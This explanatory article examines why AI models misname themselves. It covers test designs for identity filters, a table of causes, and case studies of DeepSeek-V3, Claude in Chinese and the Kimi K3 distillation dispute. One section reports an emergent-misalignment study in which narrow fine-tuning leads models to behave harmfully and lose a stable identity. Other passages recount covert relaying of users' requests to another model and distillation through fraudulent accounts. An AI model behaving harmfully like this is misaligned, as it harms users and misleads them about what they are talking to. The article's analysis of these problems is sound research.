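The surveys compare finished models whose training data is mostly secret. If one model names OpenAI in 77 percent of answers and another in 2 percent, the first developer may have filtered less, or it may have used less identity data or trained on different conversations. A model with no false claims might come from a company that removed all text in which rival assistants introduce themselves, or equally from one that removed none and then thoroughly trained the model to give its own name.

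Comparing versions from one company doesn't solve this, because developers change many things between versions. Comparing the two sizes of Olmo 3, whose filters partly differ, has the same problem. The *Spartacus* study recommends removing conflicting identity references from training data. This advice is reasonable but untested, since the study didn't compare models trained with and without those references.

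Most survey questions also come at the start of a new conversation. They are unlikely to detect a model that gives the right name at first but a wrong one after 30 messages, or one that cites a rival's policy only when it refuses a request.

### A before-and-after test

To measure what a filter does, a developer has to train the same model with and without it. Four versions of Wren, the invented assistant of Tallow Labs, would be enough to separate the filter's effect from that of identity data. All four would start from the same model and use the same training settings.

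| Version | Removed from the fine-tuning data | Identity data |
|---|---|---|
| A | Examples the filter flagged | None |
| B | The same number of unflagged examples | None |
| C | Examples the filter flagged | Added |
| D | The same number of unflagged examples | Added |

Versions B and D also have some unflagged examples removed, so that all four versions train on similar amounts of data. The removed unflagged examples should resemble the flagged ones in source and length. Otherwise the comparison might only show the effect of having fewer casual chats.

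Comparing A with B shows the filter's effect on its own, and comparing C with D shows what it adds once the model has learned its name. In an invented example, 20 percent of A's answers and 60 percent of B's contain false claims, while C and D both stay below 0.1 percent. These results would show that the filter works but that Tallow Labs hardly needs it for its own app. The filter might still matter to customers who fine-tune Wren further. The company could test this by giving C and D the same extra training and repeating the questions.

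The results should give a separate count for each name the model claims. Removing ChatGPT's introductions can make Claude the most likely answer, and a single total of false claims would hide that shift. The developer should also record how often each version of the model gives no name and how well it does on ordinary benchmarks, since a filter that damages the model's other abilities may not be worth using.

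Detecting a small drop in the rate of false claims requires many answers. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 8 to 4 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, the developer needs about 550 independent answers from each version of the model. For a drop from 2 to 1 percent, it needs about 2,300 from each. At these lower rates, with the 320 answers of the 190-model survey, the developer would expect about six false claims before filtering and three after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

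Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. If three filtered runs gave false identity claims at rates of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 percent and three unfiltered runs gave 1, 3 and 5 percent, the developer would need more runs to tell whether the filter had helped, because even thousands more answers from these six models wouldn't settle it.

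Some test questions should be absent from the identity data. If Wren trains on "Who are you?" and the test includes the same question, the result may measure memory of that question rather than knowledge of the name. Holding back whole languages and types of question from training gives a better estimate of what users will encounter. The judge should not know which version of the model wrote each answer.

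Testing a web filter this way is much more expensive because the developer has to repeat pretraining. The developer can reduce the cost by using smaller models or by filtering only the midtraining data. It then fine-tunes the filtered and unfiltered models into assistants on identical conversations that contain no names. Any difference in the names the models give should come from the earlier data. However, small models may learn less from rare passages than large ones do, so finding no effect at one billion parameters wouldn't rule out an effect at 100 billion.

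## Finding the cause of a false claim that remains

If the model still makes false identity claims in tests, the developer has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. Filtering more chat logs won't help if a hosting company has added a name to the system prompt. Outsiders look for causes too, usually because they suspect one company of copying another. The table lists six causes, the pattern each tends to produce, and a way to check for it.

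| Cause | Typical pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Web contamination | A famous assistant's name, which changes with the language or wording of the question | Question the base model before any fine-tuning |
| Distillation | One rival's name, perhaps with its style, or no wrong name at all | Trace who wrote the fine-tuning data |
| Reused base model | The same wrong names as an older model | Compare the two models' parameters and internal labels |
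| Hidden system prompt | A name that changes with the host or app | Count the input tokens for a one-word message |
| Requests passed to another model | A name that changes between requests, along with style and ability | Run the model's own parameters on another machine |
| Fine-tuning that disturbs identity | Many different answers where there used to be one | Ask the same question before and after fine-tuning |

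### Ruling out the wrong model

The system prompt and the route a request takes are worth checking first, because either can cause a wrong name that has nothing to do with the training data. The token count described earlier will find most hidden prompts. Forwarded requests are harder to find because a company may forward only some of them.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), DeepSeek searched incoming requests for strings that identify coding tools such as Claude Code, then silently sent some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. If so, a tester who typed "Who are you?" into an ordinary chat would have reached DeepSeek's own model, while some programmers were getting Claude's answers. A tester should therefore also ask the question through the tools that customers use. But the system prompt of a tool built for Claude may identify any connected model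 as Claude, so the tester has to read that prompt as well.

An accidentally exposed identifier can reveal which base model a developer reused. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* recounts that in March 2026, a developer was debugging with the API of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, when it returned the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" for Cursor's new model. This pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Since Kimi K2.5 often calls itself Claude, a model built on it could inherit that answer even if the new model's developer had never used Claude's text.

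### When fine-tuning breaks up an identity

A model can also lose a correct identity during fine-tuning on data unrelated to names. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, bad medical advice or insecure code. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model starts behaving harmfully on unrelated subjects.

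Researchers asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times, counted the answers that contained a correct name or maker, and grouped answers with similar meanings. A model with a stable identity should usually give a correct name or maker, and its answers should fall into very few groups. Most of the fine-tuned models gave few correct answers, and their answers fell into up to dozens of groups. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception because it still identified itself correctly, but its answers became unstable when the question also told it to reply in a Python string.

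The team also showed the models pairs of summaries of the same article, one written by the model and one by Claude, and asked them to pick their own. With one exception, the harmful training reduced their accuracy to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

These results don't show how often the models named a rival, because answers that contained no name also counted as wrong. But they suggest checking how consistent the false answers are. A model that has learned "I am Claude" from its data should give that answer fairly consistently, whereas a model whose identity has been disturbed gives varied answers. If the answers start to vary after a fine-tuning run, the developer should examine that run's data and test the model for other harmful behavior. Adding identity examples might restore the correct name without fixing that behavior.

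### DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, and users soon noticed that it called itself ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* reproduces a December 27 post by the AI researcher Lucas Beyer, who got that answer in five of eight attempts. The model correctly called itself DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. With only eight answers, the true rate of the false claim could have been anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent.

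TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* reports that the model, besides giving the wrong name, answered a question about DeepSeek's API with instructions for OpenAI's and told some of the same jokes as OpenAI's model.

Beyer thought the result gave a rough idea of what was in the training data. DeepSeek later described that data in the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the openly posted version of a paper about a later model. The peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), leaves the background on V3 to its supplement. According to the appendix, DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and noticed that some pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add OpenAI's output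 in the final phase of pretraining.

Contamination of this kind could cause the error by itself. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes tests on the base version of Olmo 3 32B, which had no training as an assistant. It claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6 percent of its answers to identity questions. After the researchers fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written entirely by people, the figure rose to 45.5 percent. Those answers taught the model to respond as an assistant, and the GPT name came from pretraining.

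But DeepSeek's account covers only the base model. The V3 that Beyer questioned had also gone through fine-tuning, the stage where text from another assistant most influences the name a model gives itself. DeepSeek's statement about web pages doesn't show who wrote the fine-tuning conversations.

DeepSeek's exchanges with the *Nature* referees don't settle it either, because they concerned R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3's base. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without such examples. This makes distillation of reasoning less likely but has little bearing on V3's ordinary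 chat data.

R1 also made the false claim. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), researchers gave R1 a story about a fictional AI and then asked R1 about its own development. In its reasoning trace, R1 planned to "clarify" that OpenAI had created it, and it said so in its answer. DeepSeek had reused some of V3's fine-tuning data for R1, so R1 could have inherited the error from that data or from V3's base model, without any new text from OpenAI.

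Contamination is therefore enough to explain V3's false claim, and it is the only cause DeepSeek has acknowledged. Nobody outside the company can rule out some distillation in fine-tuning. Anthropic's later accusations against DeepSeek concern Claude in 2026, so they are not evidence about whether DeepSeek used ChatGPT's text in 2024.

### Claude in Chinese

In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made false claims about its identity only when prompted in Chinese. It answered "ChatGPT" when asked its name and "DeepSeek" when asked which company had developed it.

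A reader of the survey asked whether this meant that Anthropic had trained Claude on DeepSeek's output in Chinese, and another replied that it was extremely unlikely. Sonnet 4.6's answers support that reply. A model distilled from DeepSeek should favor DeepSeek's name, but Sonnet 4.6 named two different companies in answer to two short questions, which looks more like guessing from several well-known assistants.

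The other causes fit poorly too. A reused base model or a disturbed identity would probably have produced errors in English as well. The survey had screened for hidden prompts, and a host that secretly substituted another model would have no obvious reason to do so only for Chinese.

In ZenMux's figures for Claude Opus 4.8, nearly all the errors in Chinese came in simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, rather than the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. This is another clue to the cause, because Chinese assistants such as DeepSeek and Qwen presumably appear far more often in simplified text. A model that relies on associations from the web would therefore be more likely to give their names in that script. Neowin mentions a similar earlier case, in which Google's Gemini Pro, when asked in Chinese, called itself Wenxin, an assistant from the Chinese company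 Baidu.

The most likely cause is web contamination combined with too little identity data in Chinese. The evidence is weaker for Opus 4.8, because its error rate also depended on the host. Anthropic could check by searching its training data for "我是DeepSeek" ("I am DeepSeek") and by adding identity examples in simplified Chinese. If the added examples stopped the errors, Anthropic would know that there had been too few, but it would still need the search to find where the wrong names came from.

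### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The dispute over Kimi K3 involves nearly all of these causes. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by two government institutes. The next day, the researchers who ran the identity-swap experiment asked the model ten times, without a system prompt, who it was. It answered "Kimi" six times and "Claude" four times.

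On July 20, the researchers asked again through the same service. K3 gave its own name in all ten answers to the direct question, and it never named Claude in 40 answers collected under four conditions. Chance is unlikely to explain the change, because the earlier result of four in ten is compatible with a true rate between 12 and 74 percent, while none in 40 implies a rate below about 7.5 percent. The researchers suspected that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. A new system prompt could have done that within three days without changing what the model had learned.

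Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a separate set of probes at about the same time. K3 claimed to be Claude mostly in response to one wording of the question, while the Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never claimed to be Claude in 48 answers each. When he wrote the start of K3's answer and let the model continue, it produced dated identifiers such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which programmers use to select a version of Claude. Claude models don't give these identifiers when describing themselves.

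The identifiers suggest that K3 itself wrote those answers, rather than Claude served under the Kimi name, and that K3 had trained on text from programs that use Claude. A company that collects Claude's answers in bulk might store such an identifier beside each one, but the same strings appear in public code and documentation, so they could have come from either distillation or contamination.

Greenblatt's other findings make the cause harder to identify. In its reasoning, K3 named OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic as a maker it should avoid claiming. Moonshot may have trained the model mainly against calling itself ChatGPT, which would have left "Claude" as the most likely wrong answer. Greenblatt also found that K3 expressed its values similarly to Claude, but that its reasoning style was closer to that of OpenAI's models.

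On July 22, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model for K3 and of building an internal platform to distill US models on a large scale (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* summarizes his post). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration presented this as technology theft while still defending open models in general.

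Moonshot's reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian pointed out that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15 (a day earlier than the government institutes' date). He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness World Record. Outside experts objected that the government had not justified its claims and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries.

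Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's output, but weaker against distillation in general, because Moonshot could have used older Claude models for months and added some of Fable's answers in a short final round of fine-tuning. The copyright objection concerns whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened.

Anthropic had made its own accusation five months earlier, in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, to Moonshot. Anthropic based the attribution on request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, not on any text a Kimi model had generated about itself.

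In September, Anthropic added over 23 million exchanges from May to July. It also alleged that Moonshot had used Claude to answer some Kimi customers without telling them. Over one ten-day period, it counted almost 300,000 relayed requests from 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so no single account would have stood out by volume. Moonshot allegedly saved some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models.

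If this is right, some Kimi users who read "I'm Claude" may have received a true answer. Anthropic didn't date the ten-day period, so we can't tell whether it included the July 17 test. Relaying alone also doesn't explain Greenblatt's results well. It doesn't account for the identifiers, and a relay that ignored the content of questions would not produce Claude's name mostly for one wording. The cleanest test is to run K3's own parameters on a machine that Moonshot doesn't control and question the model there. Moonshot had planned to release the parameters by July 27.

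The September allegations only partly support the White House. Anthropic wrote that most of the relayed requests went to Opus models, and that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The attempt on Fable it describes was by another Chinese company, Zhipu. Xian's reply came two months before these allegations and addressed only the timing.

Anthropic's logs are more direct evidence than K3's answers, but outsiders can't inspect them. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and used its February statement to argue for export controls on chips. K3 probably learned to call itself Claude in training. Determining whether it learned this from distilled answers, the web or both requires evidence other than the name.

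### Why a name is weak evidence

How much a wrong name reveals about distillation depends on how often it would appear without distillation:

odds after seeing the name = odds before × P(name | distilled) ÷ P(name | not distilled)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of models distilled from Claude call themselves Claude, as do 10 percent of other models. If a model calls itself Claude, the odds that it was distilled from Claude triple. Prior odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, would become 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If the model gives its correct name instead, the probability falls only from 20 to 16 percent.

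If distillers filter their data and only 5 percent of their models still call themselves Claude, seeing the name would halve the odds that a model was distilled from Claude. This is because models trained on carelessly scraped web text would give that answer more often than models distilled from Claude on filtered data.

A model can name an assistant that nobody could have distilled in the ordinary sense. A reader of the 102-model survey wrote that some models claim to be Siri or Alexa even though they were trained on text from before 2022 and had no name in their fine-tuning data. The comment included no data, but it is consistent with the explanation that a model guesses the best-known assistant.

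If a model gives its correct name, that doesn't prove it was trained independently of other assistants. The table compares Anthropic's allegations against companies with how often those companies' models called themselves Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges | Claims to be Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May–July 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B: 0.6% |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May–July 2026 | Kimi K3: 4 in 10 on July 17, 0 in 40 on July 20 |
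| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July 2026 | GLM 5.2: 0 in 10 |

Some of the alleged exchanges may have come too late to influence the tested models. Still, Anthropic specifically alleged that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5. If that is true, the largest campaign Anthropic has measured had almost no effect on the name the models give themselves.

A single phrase rule can remove the name from distilled answers, but that doesn't always prevent the false claim. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, the researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from each of several assistants and deleted every example that contained a model's or company's name. They then fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 32B on the rest. After training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, it called itself Claude in 52.8 percent of tests, compared with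 2.8 percent after training on human answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the rate at which it claimed to be a GPT model to 70.5 percent. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

This result shows that writing style can lead a model to claim a particular name, which the experiments with invented characters could only suggest. The effect came mostly from style. When the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" language, such as "Brazil have many cities", the effect nearly disappeared in two of three models that had already been through assistant training. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept somewhat under half of it. The version named in a false claim was also an unreliable guide to the source of the data, because the fine-tuned models mostly named older and more famous models from the same family as the one that had written their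 data.

The experiment was small, with one training run per setup and 22 questions asked eight times each. Assistant training also weakened the effect to varying degrees, and some finished models barely changed. A distiller who removes the names, rewrites the style and adds strong identity data could therefore hide most of the evidence a user can see.

An honest developer might take all three steps for good reasons. The Tülu 3 team filtered out rivals' names and published which models had written its data. Filtering names is concealment only when the developer means to keep the source of the data secret, and no test of the finished model can reveal that intention. The best evidence is a record of which model wrote each part of the data, which a developer who deletes the names should keep separately.
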